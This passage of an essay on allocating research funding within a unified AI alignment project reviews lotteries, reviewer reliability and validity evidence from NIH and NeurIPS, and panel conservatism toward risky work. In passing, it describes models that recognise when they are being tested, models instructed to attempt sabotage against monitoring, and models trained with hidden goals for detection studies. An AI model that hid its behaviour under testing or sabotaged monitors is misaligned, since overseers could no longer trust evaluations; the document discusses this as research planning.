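Works in Progress' *We don't know how to fix science* points out that lotteries make good work less likely to get money if reviewers can recognise it, and that reviewers do seem to do better than chance, especially at picking the research that others later cite most. Suppose a panel can sort 30 proposals into three groups of ten, with chances of success of 20%, 10% and 2% per proposal. Funding the top group gives two expected successes, while drawing ten from all 30 gives about one. Excluding the bottom group from the draw raises this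 to 1.5. The project loses very little if it funds the clear winners outright and draws only among proposals close to the cut-off.

A random draw can also help a project detect when it is wrongly stopping agendas. If it picked one of its lowest-rated agendas at random to continue at each review, it would gradually learn whether its panel's low ratings were right, though with only a dozen agendas this would take years.

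Avin would not use a lottery for very expensive projects, which could tie up the whole fund or run out of money halfway. Nor would he use one for urgent research on a set question, such as work on an ongoing epidemic, except perhaps to save time when choosing between nearly equal approaches. A unified project's largest experiments would be very expensive, and much of its alignment work might have a close deadline. Lotteries would therefore suit its small exploratory grants and its choices between nearly equal proposals better than its main programmes.

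A small protected share may also be too little for costly experiments. Kitcher considers methods that achieve little until enough people work on them. In his model, a method with a fraction *x* of the people it needs reaches 3*x*² − 2*x*³ of its full chance of success. Suppose A and B each need all ten teams to reach their full chances of 50% and 30%. Putting every team on A gives a 50% chance that at least one method succeeds. Putting six on A and four on B, which did best when returns diminished from the start, gives only 40%, even if the outcomes are independent.

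A project should set a minimum viable size for each protected agenda and support only as many as it can fund at that size. If each needs 8% of the project's resources, a 25% share can cover three, and spreading it across ten could leave all of them too weak to succeed. A golden ticket should likewise pay for a whole team if one researcher could not start the agenda alone. Minimum sizes will differ widely. *Is Lottery a Better Way of Resource Distribution than Baseline Funding* (Sakamoto, 2023) compares giving larger sums to a few scientists chosen by lot with giving everyone a small, stable sum, which may encourage long-term research. A theorist in agent foundations could do a lot with a small, stable sum, but a team that needs to train a large model could not.

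Such a team could save up its computing time. A quarter of a data centre for a year equals the whole of it for 13 weeks, which would allow a much larger experiment than the team could otherwise run. The project's leaders would be reluctant to give up every processor for three months, so they should agree the dates before the year begins.

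## Whether panels can tell which research will succeed

Even when a project reserves part of its budget, someone still has to rank the rest of the work and decide which protected proposals are sound. How far to trust a panel's judgement on this depends on two properties of its ratings. *Reliability* is the degree to which different reviewers or panels give the same work the same rating. A project can measure it within weeks by asking a second panel to rate the same work. *Predictive validity* is the degree to which ratings forecast how the work turns out. To measure it, a project has to wait until the research succeeds or fails, and people have to agree on what counts as success.

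### Agreement and accuracy

Reviewers can agree and still be wrong. Cortes and Lawrence (2021), in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, imagine two committees that both choose papers by counting each paper's references, and so would make the same bad choices. Alignment reviewers might all favour methods that make today's models behave better, and they would be wrong if the improvement disappeared in more capable models.

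Automated reviewers could make this problem worse. *APRES* (2026) reports that committees of language models agree with each other more often than human committees did at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. Part of the comparison uses two runs of the same model, which will tend to make the same mistakes.

Reviewers can also disagree and still be useful together. Suppose an agenda's success depends equally on its mathematics and its engineering, and the quality of one is unrelated to the quality of the other. If a mathematician rates only the mathematics and an engineer rates only the engineering, their ratings will not correlate, but their average could still predict success very well. A different mathematician and engineer would reach much the same average. Disagreement within a panel is therefore weaker evidence against its ratings than disagreement between two panels with the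 same mix of expertise.

Disagreement between panels limits how well either can predict which research will succeed. If the ratings of two equivalent panels correlate at *R*, and their errors are random, neither panel's ratings can correlate with the outcome at more than √*R*. When *R* is 0.2, the limit is about 0.45.

### Forty-three reviewers and 25 applications

*Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications* (Pier, Brauer and colleagues, 2018) recreated NIH's review process with 43 reviewers in four mock study sections. The reviewers judged 25 real R01 grant applications in cancer research. NIH had funded 16 of these on the first attempt and the other nine after revision.

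According to the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Reviewers of NIH grants cannot distinguish the good from the great*, reviewers did not agree about the quality of NIH grant applications, either in their scores or in their written comments. The result seemed to depend more on who reviewed an application than on what it proposed. Each reviewer was consistent, but reviewers differed in how harshly they scored a given number of weaknesses.

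Discussion increased agreement within grant review panels but not between them. *Studying NIH Grant Peer Review* (Carnes and Pier, 2017) reports agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. Agreement between individual reviewers was 0.08 before the panels met. After discussion, it was 0.67 within panels and −0.05 between them. During the meetings, reviewers often told each other what a particular score ought to mean, and each panel seems to have developed its own standard. People running a unified project with one panel would see only the agreement within that panel, and could easily mistake it for evidence that the panel was right.

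NIH eventually funded all 25 applications, so the experiment did not include any really poor ones. Leaving out poor applications can lower the measured agreement between reviewers, as Erosheva, Martinková and Lee show in *Local versus global inter-rater reliability for evaluating the internal validity*. They analysed 72 applications to a biomedical programme, each scored by three experts. The estimated reliability of a single reviewer's score was about 0.4 across all 72 applications, but low and sometimes exactly zero when they kept only those with the best scores. Good applications differ less from one another, and small samples of similar applications can produce an estimate of zero even when reviewers agree somewhat.

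Pier's results therefore do not show that reviewers can't tell good applications from bad ones. But a unified project would mostly choose among agendas that had already passed some screening, as NASA did when its panel gave eight missions the same top rating for science. Erosheva and colleagues suggest separating the screening of proposals from the choice among finalists. Reviewers who rate every proposal on a scale from hopeless to superb may not use the top of the scale very carefully, and might do better if a second round asked them to compare only the finalists.

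### How many reviewers would be enough

Adding reviewers is the obvious remedy. *How many reviewers are required to obtain reliable evaluations* (Forscher, Cox and colleagues, 2019) describes a study in which 412 scientists reviewed 48 R01 applications, producing about 26 reviews each. The researchers estimate that the average of three reviewers' overall scores has a reliability of 0.2, and that reaching 0.5 would take 12 reviewers. The reviewers never met, and NIH had eventually funded all of these applications too.

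If one reviewer's ratings have reliability *r*, the average of *k* independent reviewers' ratings has reliability *kr*/(1 + (*k* − 1)*r*). The table applies this formula to three sets of reviews. One set is 15,000 reviews of social science proposals, in which Jerrim (2020) found a correlation between reviewers of only 0.2.

| Reviews | 1 reviewer | 3 reviewers | 6 reviewers | 12 reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
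| NIH applications, all eventually funded (Forscher and colleagues) | 0.08 | 0.20 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| Social science proposals (Jerrim) | 0.20 | 0.43 | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| Biomedical applications of all qualities (Erosheva and colleagues, lower estimate) | 0.37 | 0.64 | 0.78 | 0.88 |

A unified project with a dozen agendas could ask 12 people to study each one closely, whereas NIH could not find enough reviewers to do this for its tens of thousands of applications. The project would have to collect the ratings before the reviewers met, because the formula only works if they judge independently. In a field as small as alignment, many reviewers would also know the teams personally.

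Forscher and colleagues estimate that even more reviewers, at least 17, are needed to rate the importance of research with a reliability of 0.5. Importance is also where alignment researchers disagree most. Ratings of the applicant were the most reliable, perhaps because reviewers can count publications and past grants, but Forscher and colleagues point out that such a count can be reliable without being valid.

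They also counted the kinds of words reviewers used in their critiques, and estimated that a reliability of 0.5 would require 86 reviewers. Word counts are a crude measure of what a critique means. Still, the result should worry NIH, which wants its staff to rely less on scores and more on written reviews.

Choosing reviewers more carefully may not help much. In *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise*, pairs of reviewers agreed on whether an application deserved funding for 81–82% of the poorer applications but only 33–35% of the best ones. Pairs with more expertise agreed no more often than pairs with less. Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues (2026), in *Why do reviewers disagree?*, looked for causes of disagreement in 134,991 reviews from four Norwegian funders. They tested factors including reviewers' similarity, experience and expertise, and most of the effects were small.

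### The NeurIPS experiments

NeurIPS has twice tested its decisions on machine-learning papers. In 2014 the conference's chairs, Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence, sent about a tenth of the submissions to two independent committees. The 2021 chairs repeated the experiment on a larger scale and did not tell either committee that a paper had a duplicate. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) describes the 2021 experiment.

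| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers judged twice | 166 | 882 |
| Papers on which the committees disagreed | 25.9% | 23.0% |
| Disagreement expected if both had chosen at random | 37.5% | 35.1% |
| Accepted papers that the other committee rejected | 49% | 51% |
| Rejected papers that the other committee accepted | 17.5% | 14.9% |
| Correlation between the committees' average scores | 0.55 | 0.59 |

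The committees did better than chance, but other reviewers would have rejected about half the papers they accepted. Many of the disagreements were about borderline papers. If a borderline acceptance and a borderline rejection count as agreement, the 2021 disagreement rate falls from 23% to 16%.

The two committees agreed least about which papers were best. In 2021 one committee chose 29 of the duplicated papers for special presentations and the other chose 25, with only three in common. This may be partly because the committees also considered which papers would interest a broad audience. Beygelzimer and colleagues conclude that a more selective conference would make more arbitrary decisions. A unified project that used its panel to drop the weakest third of its agendas would be using it for something panels do fairly well. If the project gave most of its processors to the two highest-rated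 agendas, it would be relying on the part of the ranking most likely to change with different reviewers.

Cortes and Lawrence traced the disagreement to individual opinion. They divided each score into a part that reviewers shared, a part due to a reviewer's general harshness, and a part specific to that reviewer's view of that paper. After they removed harshness, the shared part had a variance of 1.28 and the individual part 1.27, so individual opinion accounted for about half of the remaining variance. They do not want to eliminate this variation completely, because if a committee has to make mistakes, it may be better not to always make them about the same kind of paper.

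Nobody appears to have repeated the NeurIPS experiment since 2021. *Change the Funnel, Not Who May Submit* (2026) still uses the two NeurIPS experiments to argue for changing conference review. *The Review Lottery* (Huang, 2026) estimates disagreement indirectly by simulating second committees for ICLR, another large machine-learning conference. The simulated committees disagree on 20–25% of papers from 2017 to 2025, with no clear trend. The method predicted somewhat less disagreement at NeurIPS in 2021 than the experiment found, so the real figure for ICLR may be a little higher.

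### What NIH's scores forecast

Evidence on whether peer review scores predict research results comes mainly from NIH, which has funded enough grants for researchers to compare the two. According to a literature review cited in a *Registered report protocol* on reviewer agreement, peer review is "at best, a weak predictor of future research performance". The two best-known analyses use the same data but seem to contradict each other.

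Danielle Li and Leila Agha (2015) examined whether peer-review scores predicted the output of 137,215 R01 grants that NIH funded between 1980 and 2008. They compared grants from the same study section and year, and controlled for the applicant's past publications, earlier grants, experience and institution. A score about ten percentile points worse was associated with 7% fewer papers, 19% fewer papers among the most-cited 1%, 15% fewer citations and 14% fewer patents building on the grant's papers. Since the controls covered most of what a reader could learn from an applicant's CV, the reviewers had probably learned something from the proposals themselves.

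Fang, Bowen and Casadevall (2016), in *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity*, reanalysed the 102,740 of these grants that scored at the 20th percentile or better. Applications with worse scores seldom get funded, so most close decisions fall within this range. Percentiles explained only about 1% of the variation in citations. Grants at the 2nd percentile or better stood out, but from the 3rd to the 20th the scores predicted very little about productivity. When a grant with above-median citations was paired with one with below-median citations, the more cited grant had the better score only 54% of the time. Of the grants with a perfect percentile of zero, 17% produced no citations.

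### Why both results can be true

Li and Agha measured average differences between grants, while Fang and colleagues asked how well scores forecast individual grants. Fang and colleagues estimate that a grant gets 9.6 fewer citations for each percentile point added to its score. A grant at the 5th percentile should therefore get about 96 more citations than one at the 15th, which is a lot when the median grant in their sample gets about 128. But grants with the same score typically differ from the average for that score by about 600 citations, because a few are enormously successful. The average advantage is real but far too small to be useful for forecasting a single grant's citations.

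NIH can benefit from a small average advantage because it spreads its money over thousands of grants, but a unified project choosing between two agendas could not. If ratings and outcomes both follow bell curves and have a correlation of ρ, the agenda with the better rating turns out better with probability ½ + arcsin(ρ)/π. Fang and colleagues' result implies a correlation of about 0.09, which gives a 53% chance. This is only a rough guide because citations don't follow a bell curve. Even a correlation of 0.5 would give a 67% chance.

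The two analyses also cover different ranges of scores. If ratings have a correlation of 0.5 with outcomes across all proposals, the correlation among the top fifth by rating is only about 0.26, even though the reviewers are no worse at their job. Fang and colleagues' cut-off roughly halved the spread of scores in the data, but this explains only part of their result. If each point had been associated with the same drop in citations throughout Li and Agha's wider sample, the scores would still have explained less than 3% of the variation.

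Neither analysis includes applications that NIH rejected, so neither can show how many excellent proposals reviewers turned away or how well they screened out hopeless ones, which may be their most useful work. Comparing funded applicants with rejected ones would be unfair, because a grant helps a scientist publish whether or not the proposal was good.

Conferences partly avoid this problem, because authors can publish a rejected paper elsewhere. Cortes and Lawrence found 680 papers that NeurIPS had rejected in 2014, and those with better scores had received more citations. Among the 414 accepted papers they studied, the correlation between score and citations was only 0.05, with a standard error of about the same size. They conclude that reviewers were good at identifying poor papers and bad at identifying good ones. But a sample of 414 is too small to detect a correlation as weak as the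 one at NIH, so scores may have weakly predicted citations among the accepted papers too.

In Li and Agha's data, about 1% of the grants had percentiles worse than 50, and NIH must have funded these against the ranking. They did better than their scores would suggest, so staff who occasionally overrule a panel may know something it missed. But this is little evidence about how well staff would choose if they overruled panels routinely, as NIH's could under the new rules.

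Citations also measure attention. The scientists who review proposals belong to the same communities as those who later cite the papers, and may share their enthusiasms. If a field is wrong about what matters, its panels will rate the wrong work highly and its researchers will cite it, so the ratings will look valid. Patents are a partial check because they depend less on academic taste.

### The outcome that alignment lacks

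A popular alignment paper may describe a method that is easy to use on current models but fails on the first model that can tell it is being tested. Citations would not reveal this failure in advance, and some might come from papers that criticise the method. Alignment researchers care most about whether a method will work on systems capable of serious harm. No one has been able to observe that yet, so there is no way to check whether reviewers' ratings predict it.

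Even when feedback on reviewers' judgments arrives, it may come too late. Li and Agha could count citations up to 2013 for grants that began as early as 1980. A unified project that expected to train a dangerous system in two years could not wait that long to find out which reviewers to trust. If the feedback came from a disaster, there might be no later decisions to improve.

A good outcome would also be hard to interpret. The project would probably have used several methods on an advanced model, so if the model behaved well, nobody could be sure which methods had mattered or whether any had been necessary.

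The evidence on reliability applies to alignment better than the evidence on validity does, because it concerns how people judge proposals, not how the research turns out. Alignment reviewers probably agree with each other less than NIH reviewers do, since they disagree about what the problem is as well as how to solve it. The evidence on validity mostly supports caution. Alignment reviewers lack the measurable outcome and century of experience that medical reviewers can draw on, and even medical reviewers' scores are a weak guide to which good proposals will do best.

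### What a project could measure instead

A project could ask reviewers and teams to register predictions before each review. For example, a reviewer might give a 70% chance that by March a team's method will detect at least nine in ten lies planted in the next model, with few false alarms. A common score for such a forecast is (*p* − *o*)², where *p* is the stated probability and *o* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. The reviewer scores 0.09 if the method works and 0.49 if it fails, while someone who always says 50% scores 0.25 either way.

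Registered predictions would stop people from claiming afterwards that they had expected a result. But teams would prefer easy targets, so someone else should write the questions. A team that gets more processors is also more likely to meet its target, which would make an influential panel's optimism partly self-fulfilling. Forecasters should therefore state what resources they assume the team will have. If the panel stops an agenda, nobody can score the forecasts about it. To test such forecasts, the project could continue a few low-rated agendas anyway, perhaps chosen by lottery. Some research also produces little that anyone can check within six months. In agent foundations, for example, reviewers could forecast whether a proof will survive scrutiny, but not whether the theorem will matter.

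Results on current models are the most direct evidence available. They would be more informative if the project tested methods on models that the researchers had not used to develop them. Suppose a method detects 90% of planted lies in the model it was built for, 85% in the next model and 60% in the one after that. The decline matters more than the original success, and with each new model the project can check whether its reviewers expected it. These experiments are still only stand-ins for tests on much more advanced systems. A method can work on three models in a row and fail on the fourth, if the fourth is the first that can recognise when it is being tested.

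The project could also track each reviewer's forecasts and give more weight to reviewers who forecast well. A reviewer who is right on 65% of yes-or-no questions would need about 44 of them to show clearly that they were doing better than chance, and more if many of the questions depended on the same model. With a dozen agendas and two questions about each, that would take two rounds of review. A good record on the next model's behaviour might also be weak evidence of good judgement about systems five years away. The best short-term forecasters could be specialists in iterative alignment who understand current models very well but have never thought hard about models that deceive.

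All these substitutes work best for research that produces measurable results quickly. If a project based its ratings on them, it would gradually move resources towards such research, whether or not that research was most needed.

### Two panels for the same agendas

A unified project could test how good its panel was by appointing a second one. It would list qualified reviewers, balance the list by specialty and divide it at random between the two panels. Both panels would rate the same agendas from the same evidence, without contact with each other. Every reviewer would record ratings and forecasts before and after their panel's discussion, so the project could see whether discussion had made the forecasts more accurate or only more similar.

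One round with a dozen agendas would not be enough to measure how well the two panels agree. If their ratings had a correlation of 0.5, the 95% confidence interval would run from about −0.1 to 0.8, which covers anything from no agreement to very strong agreement. The project could get a better estimate by also asking both panels to rate each team's possible additions. With 60 independent ratings, the interval would run from about 0.3 to 0.7. The actual interval would be somewhat wider, because additions to the same agenda are not independent.

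The project could use this comparison to decide what to change. If the panels disagreed but their combined ratings predicted results well, a larger panel would help. If they agreed but predicted poorly, adding similar reviewers would only repeat a shared mistake, and the project would need people with different starting assumptions. If they disagreed and predicted poorly, the project should use them to remove unsound work and choose among the rest in some other way. If they agreed and predicted well, the project would be justified in giving their ratings more power, at least over research that produces results quickly.

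The project would also need a rule for cases where the panels disagreed. NeurIPS accepted a paper if either committee recommended it, unless someone found a fatal flaw. That rule would reduce false stops but cost more money. In 2021 each committee accepted about 200 of the duplicated papers, and at least one committee supported 302, so a project that followed the rule might have to fund about 50% more agendas than a single panel would recommend.

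A fund like the Alignment Project could try this without waiting for a unified project, by sending its whole shortlist to a second panel. It would learn within weeks how far two groups of alignment experts agree. To learn whether either group was right, it would have to follow the proposals for years, including the rejected ones that found money elsewhere.

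## Whether panels penalise risky and unfamiliar work

If most alignment researchers distrust unfamiliar ideas, two separate panels of them will agree in rating those ideas too low. *Conservatism* is a tendency to rate risky or unfamiliar work lower than its expected value warrants. Scientists often complain about it, but Azoulay and Greenblatt (2025), in *Does Peer Review Penalize Scientific Risk Taking?*, point out that there is surprisingly little evidence for it.

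### Novelty, failure and spread

When people call research risky, they may mean that it is novel, that it will probably fail, or that its possible results range from worthless to extremely valuable. These properties often occur together, but Azoulay and Greenblatt give examples where they don't. In the 1980s Barry Marshall and Robin Warren proposed that a bacterium causes stomach ulcers, against decades of medical opinion that blamed stress and acid. The idea was very novel but fairly easy to test. Making insulin by gene splicing in the late 1970s was less novel, because the basic technique already existed, but the teams could easily have failed at the practical steps or lost the race to a rival.

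Three invented projects show why the chance of failure and the spread of outcomes need separate treatment.

| Project | Chance of success | Value if it succeeds | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe improvement | 90% | 10 | 9 |
| Long shot with a large prize | 10% | 200 | 20 |
| Long shot with a small prize | 10% | 10 | 1 |

A panel might compare three projects: a safe improvement, a long shot with a small payoff, and a long shot with a large payoff. Both long shots will probably fail, but only the one with the large payoff has a wide spread of outcomes. If the panel rates both below the safe improvement, it is right about the first long shot but conservative about the second. Any of the three projects could be novel or familiar.

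Alignment agendas combine novelty, risk and potential payoff in different ways. AI control is fairly new, but researchers can run many of its experiments on current models, and even a partial success would be useful. Agent foundations is older and looks less likely to succeed, but success could be worth much more. A project that set aside money for "novel" research might therefore fund control when it meant to fund long shots.

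### How averaging treats a divided panel

Carson, Graff Zivin and Shrader suggest in *Choose Your Moments* (2023) that funding agencies are conservative partly because they average reviewers' scores. Novel ideas are less likely to get high ratings from every reviewer, so they are less likely to win funding.

Suppose five reviewers judge two agendas. All five think agenda A would be worth 20 units to the project, and they give it 7 out of 10. Two of them think agenda B would be worth 100 units and give it a 10, while the other three think it worthless and give it a 1. A averages 7 and B averages 4.6, so A ranks higher. But if each reviewer is equally likely to be right, B's expected value is 40 units, twice A's.

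Averaging the reviewers' estimates of value would have given the right answer. But the scale stops at 10, so the two enthusiasts could not show that they thought B five times as valuable as A. A panel that averages scores on a short scale can make this mistake whenever a few agendas might be worth far more than the rest, even if none of its members dislikes risk.

Scientists may give less weight to the average of reviewers' scores than funding agencies do. *Choose Your Moments* describes a choice experiment in which a large sample of active biomedical researchers differed systematically from funding agencies in how they used these scores. An agency that averages scores could therefore be more conservative than the reviewers who give them.

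### Anonymous proposals at a medical school

*Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier* (Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues, 2016) reports an experiment inside a real grant competition at an American medical school. The competition attracted 150 short proposals for research on hormone-related diseases. Each of 142 reviewers scored 15 randomly assigned proposals for likely impact, from 1 to 10, without seeing the applicants' names.

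The researchers measured novelty by counting the pairs of subject keywords in each proposal that had never appeared together in the medical literature. They estimated that the most novel proposal would score about 2.7 points below the least novel one, after adjusting for factors including topic, length and the applicant's publication record. A straight line fits the pattern poorly, because the most novel fifth of proposals accounted for most of the penalty, while among the less novel proposals, small increases in novelty went with higher scores.

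This estimate is less reliable than the random assignment might suggest, because Boudreau and colleagues randomly assigned reviewers to proposals but could not randomise how novel the proposals were. They also had the background data they needed only for proposals from the university itself, about half of the total. They acknowledge that very novel ideas may actually be weaker on average.

The most novel proposals divided reviewers no more than the others did, which counts against the argument about averaging. Their scores had a low average and an ordinary spread, so a funder looking for disagreement would not have found them. If alignment reviewers respond to unfamiliar agendas in the same way, publishing the spread of their votes will do little to help those agendas.

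The experiment gives firmer evidence on the effect of reviewers' expertise, because the researchers could match reviewers to proposals at random. Reviewers whose own research was closest to a proposal scored it about one point lower than those whose research was furthest away. Boudreau and colleagues think the closest experts noticed more of the proposal's flaws. If only these experts' scores had counted, the average proposal would have moved about 32 places in the ranking of 150.

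The choice of reviewers could therefore change the ranking of alignment agendas. If specialists judge agent foundations while a mixed group judges AI control, AI control starts with an advantage. A unified project could avoid this by having the same people rate every agenda, or by correcting each score for how close the reviewer's own work is to the agenda.

### Criticism and praise

Lane, Teplitskiy and colleagues (2021), in *Conservatism Gets Funded?*, studied what happens when reviewers learn each other's scores. In two medical research competitions, 369 reviewers scored 97 proposals. The researchers then showed most of them an invented range of scores, presented as coming from other reviewers, and let them revise their own. The researchers chose whether each of these reviewers saw higher or lower scores.

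On average, reviewers lowered their scores by 0.73 points after seeing lower scores and raised them by 0.46 after seeing higher ones. In the second competition, they also explained their decisions. One reviewer who had given a proposal a 5 saw scores ranging from 1 to 3, cut the score to 3, and wrote that the applicants had not controlled for an important factor. Reviewers who saw higher scores were more likely to write that they trusted their own judgement.

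The difference is less clear among proposals with middling scores, the only ones for which reviewers could have seen either higher or lower scores. In the simplest comparison, reviewers lowered their own scores by 0.63 points after seeing lower ones and raised them by 0.56 after seeing higher ones, which is too close to establish a difference. The gap was wider when the researchers compared responses from the same reviewer.

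Lane and colleagues looked at 160 reviews in which the invented range happened to match the other reviewers' actual scores. Reviewers lowered 40 of these scores and raised only 14. In a ranking based on these reviews, four of the ten original winners in one competition and two of the five in the other would have lost their place. The scores also moved closer together, as they did within the mock NIH panels after discussion.

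The experiment did not measure how risky the proposals were or follow what became of them. It supports the claim that panels are conservative only if risky proposals have more visible weaknesses than safe ones. That seems likely in alignment, where a critic of an ambitious theory can always name a step that nobody yet knows how to do. In the earlier example, the three sceptics would then lower the two enthusiasts' scores by more than the enthusiasts could raise theirs.

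### Which grants NIH renewed

The closest evidence on how panels treat ongoing research is Azoulay and Greenblatt's study of what happened when R01 grants ended and researchers could apply to renew them. It covers 103,164 funding periods between 1980 and 2015, 45% of which led to a renewal.

They measured risk in four ways, using the papers each grant had produced. A grant counted as risky if its papers ranged from highly cited to rarely cited, or if a paper was *disruptive*, meaning that later researchers cited it without citing the older work it built on. It also counted if the researcher had switched to new topics, or had worked on combinations of topics that no comparable NIH grantee had proposed to study. The table shows how renewal rates for grants in the bottom and top tenths of each measure differed from those in the middle, in percentage points.

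| Measure of risk | Least risky | Most risky | Gap between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Range of citations | +5.1 | −4.4 | 9.5 |
| Disruption | +8.9 | −2.2 | 11.1 |
| Pivoting | +4.1 | −2.8 | 6.9 |
| Standing out from peers | +2.7 | −1.3 | 4.0 |

On every measure, the safest work gained more than the riskiest work lost. For disruption, the advantage of the least disruptive grants accounts for four-fifths of the gap between them and the most disruptive grants, and the most disruptive grants did better than those just below them. NIH's reviewers seem to have rewarded predictable research at least as much as they penalised risky research.

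These comparisons control for the researcher's age, past citations and earlier funding, among other things, but they don't prove that risk caused the lower renewal rates. A careless laboratory with one lucky success can have the same range of citations as a bold one. Researchers who had moved to a new topic might also have applied for a new grant instead of renewing the old one. Azoulay and Greenblatt think most researchers did apply for renewal, because the share of grants renewed in 2015 was about the same as the success rate among applicants. But the application rate could still have been lower among researchers who had changed topics.

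Other gaps in the data probably make the penalty look smaller than it is. The study leaves out projects that NIH never funded and grants that produced no papers, which would include many risky projects that failed.

### Whether the penalty is too large

Some penalty may be justified, since researchers can be overconfident about their own ideas. To find out whether NIH's penalty was excessive, Azoulay and Greenblatt looked at the grants it renewed. The riskier ones later received more citations in patents on all four measures, although the result for the range of citations reversed once they controlled for earlier productivity. If risky grants that pass do better than safe ones that pass, reviewers may be holding risky proposals to a higher standard. This is suggestive, but a change of standard would affect the grants that only just passed or only just failed, and we can learn little about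 those from the average renewed grant.

The penalty was also larger for new investigators on most measures. Azoulay and Greenblatt argue that funders have more to learn from letting newcomers take risks, because reviewers know less about what they might achieve. Alignment is a young field in which many capable researchers have short records, so a panel that judged risky work as NIH's panels do would penalise them most.

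Novelty had the opposite effect. Grants that used recently introduced combinations of keywords were more likely to be renewed, and the advantage was about as large as the penalty for risk. This is the best evidence here against a general bias towards the familiar, and it seems to contradict the findings of Boudreau and colleagues.

The two studies measure novelty differently, which may explain much of the conflict. Boudreau and colleagues counted combinations that nobody had published before. Azoulay and Greenblatt counted those that had first appeared within the previous three years, so their measure includes topics that had just become fashionable. The grants they studied had also already passed one round of review. Reviewers may like work on new topics that others are also pursuing, but still dislike work that resembles nothing else. In alignment, such reviewers would favour problems that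 the latest model had made popular.

### Long terms at the Howard Hughes Medical Institute

The Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), an American charity, funds people instead of projects. According to *The troubles with peer review for allocating research funding*, it supports its investigators for seven years or more and encourages them to take risks. In *Incentives and Creativity*, Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso (2011) compared HHMI investigators with similar scientists who depended on NIH grants, which had shorter terms, set deliverables in advance and were hard to renew after a failure.

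*make better science less limits longer time* (Guild of Scientific Troubadours, 2009) describes a study that followed 73 scientists, whom HHMI began to support between 1993 and 1995, until 2006. The researchers compared them with winners of other prestigious early-career awards, such as the Pew and Searle scholarships, who Slate says were probably of similar calibre. They gave more weight to the winners who most resembled HHMI's investigators, then compared how each group's output changed over time. HHMI's investigators produced high-impact papers at a much higher rate, and their research moved in new directions.

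Selection could account for part of this. HHMI tries to choose scientists who are about to do important work, and its selectors may have seen promise that does not show up in a publication record. If so, its investigators would have done better even with ordinary grants. The weighting can correct only for differences the researchers could measure.

HHMI's investigators also got several advantages at once. The study's conclusion, quoted in *‘Science by consensus’ impedes scientific creativity and progress*, mentions rich feedback, rewards for long-term success and encouragement to experiment. Prestige may also have helped them attract better students. So a project that copied only the long terms could not expect the same results. Azoulay and Greenblatt add that scientists may choose bolder projects when their funding is secure, so the comparison does not necessarily show that NIH's reviewers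 punish risk.

### When reviewers are right to doubt

Critics of peer review often cite ideas that experts wrongly dismissed, such as Judah Folkman's early research on how tumours grow blood vessels. His work met extreme scepticism, and few scientists would build on it for more than a decade. These examples leave out the strange ideas that experts dismissed correctly, which people have little reason to remember. Boudreau and colleagues also found signs that the closest experts, who gave the lowest scores, were better at telling the strongest proposals apart.

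Research that is likely to fail is not necessarily more valuable if it succeeds. Azoulay and Greenblatt assume that riskier research is more important when it succeeds, but they admit the evidence for this is limited. They mention the Human Genome Project, which was both very likely to succeed and very valuable. An alignment agenda that requires several unlikely breakthroughs may still produce a method no better than a simpler one.

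Alignment reviewers have a further reason for caution, because a failed alignment method could make a dangerous model look safe, whereas a failed medical grant usually just wastes money. That risk is a good reason for the project to be strict about which methods it relies on, but a much weaker reason to refuse to study a method, since the project can abandon it before any model depends on it.

### What happens when a panel asks for evidence now

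Some alignment agendas can show results much sooner than others. Researchers in iterative alignment can train a current model to give better answers and measure the improvement within weeks. A control team can instruct a model to attempt sabotage and count how often the team's monitoring system detects it. People who reverse engineer models can test individual findings today, although a full account of a large network may be years away. Researchers in agent foundations can mostly offer definitions and proofs, and some other researchers study behaviour that current models don't show.

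A panel that asks every team for results on current models will favour iterative alignment and control. Researchers whose agenda has no early results will struggle to get the staff they need to produce any. Reviewers could cause this without disliking risk, by applying the same reasonable-sounding test to everyone.

Dropping the requirement would let a team excuse any lack of progress by saying that it was too early for results. It would be better to ask what the team should have produced by now if its theory were right. A group working on agent foundations might be expected to produce a definition that resolves a known paradox, or a small artificial system that behaves as its theorem predicts. A group worried about hidden goals could train a small model to have one and test whether the group's method finds it. If the group failed, the panel would have a good reason for a low rating.

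At NIH, researchers who pivoted were less likely to win renewal, even when their original proposal had included the change. This apparent penalty would be particularly harmful in a unified project, which would want its teams to change direction when a new model made their question pointless. A panel that checks progress against the original plan will tend to favour a team that completed obsolete work over one that abandoned it. An alignment panel should ask whether a change of direction was sensible, given what the team had learned.

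### Ways to reduce the penalty

A panel could score the chance of success and the value of success separately, and leave the project to combine them. In the table of invented projects, reviewers would give the long shot with the large prize a 10% chance and a value of 200, and its expected value of 20 would rank it first. With a single overall score, a reviewer can mark it down for being unlikely to work without considering how much it could be worth.

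Small probabilities are hard to judge, however, and lowering the estimate from 10% to 2% would move that project from first place to second. Teams would also have an incentive to exaggerate the value of success, and nearly every alignment team can claim that its success might prevent a catastrophe. Reviewers should therefore estimate how much an agenda would add if the others also succeeded, but even this may be too difficult. Boudreau and colleagues found that scores for novel proposals were no more spread out than scores for other proposals, which made them wonder whether reviewers can see unusual potential in advance at all.

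The project could also change how it combines scores. Azoulay and Greenblatt suggest relying less on consensus and more on enthusiastic support. The next table applies four rules to agendas A and B from the earlier example and to agenda C, which one reviewer scores 9 and the other four each score 2.

| Rule | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all five scores | 7.0 | 4.6 | 3.4 |
| Average without the lowest score | 7.0 | 5.5 | 3.8 |
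| Average of the two highest scores | 7.0 | 10.0 | 5.5 |
| Highest score only | 7.0 | 10.0 | 9.0 |

Dropping the lowest score does not save B, because three reviewers dislike it. Using the highest score saves B but also puts C ahead of A because of a single enthusiast. A golden ticket has the same weakness. Requiring two enthusiasts is a reasonable compromise, provided they scored the agenda independently and don't work together.

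The project could protect reviewers' independence by keeping their scores from before the discussion and using them alongside the final ones. Lane and colleagues' results suggest this would matter most for agendas with a few harsh critics. The project could also require reviewers to write down the best case for each agenda before hearing anyone's objections. Lane and colleagues propose training reviewers to weigh strengths and weaknesses more evenly, but did not test whether that works.

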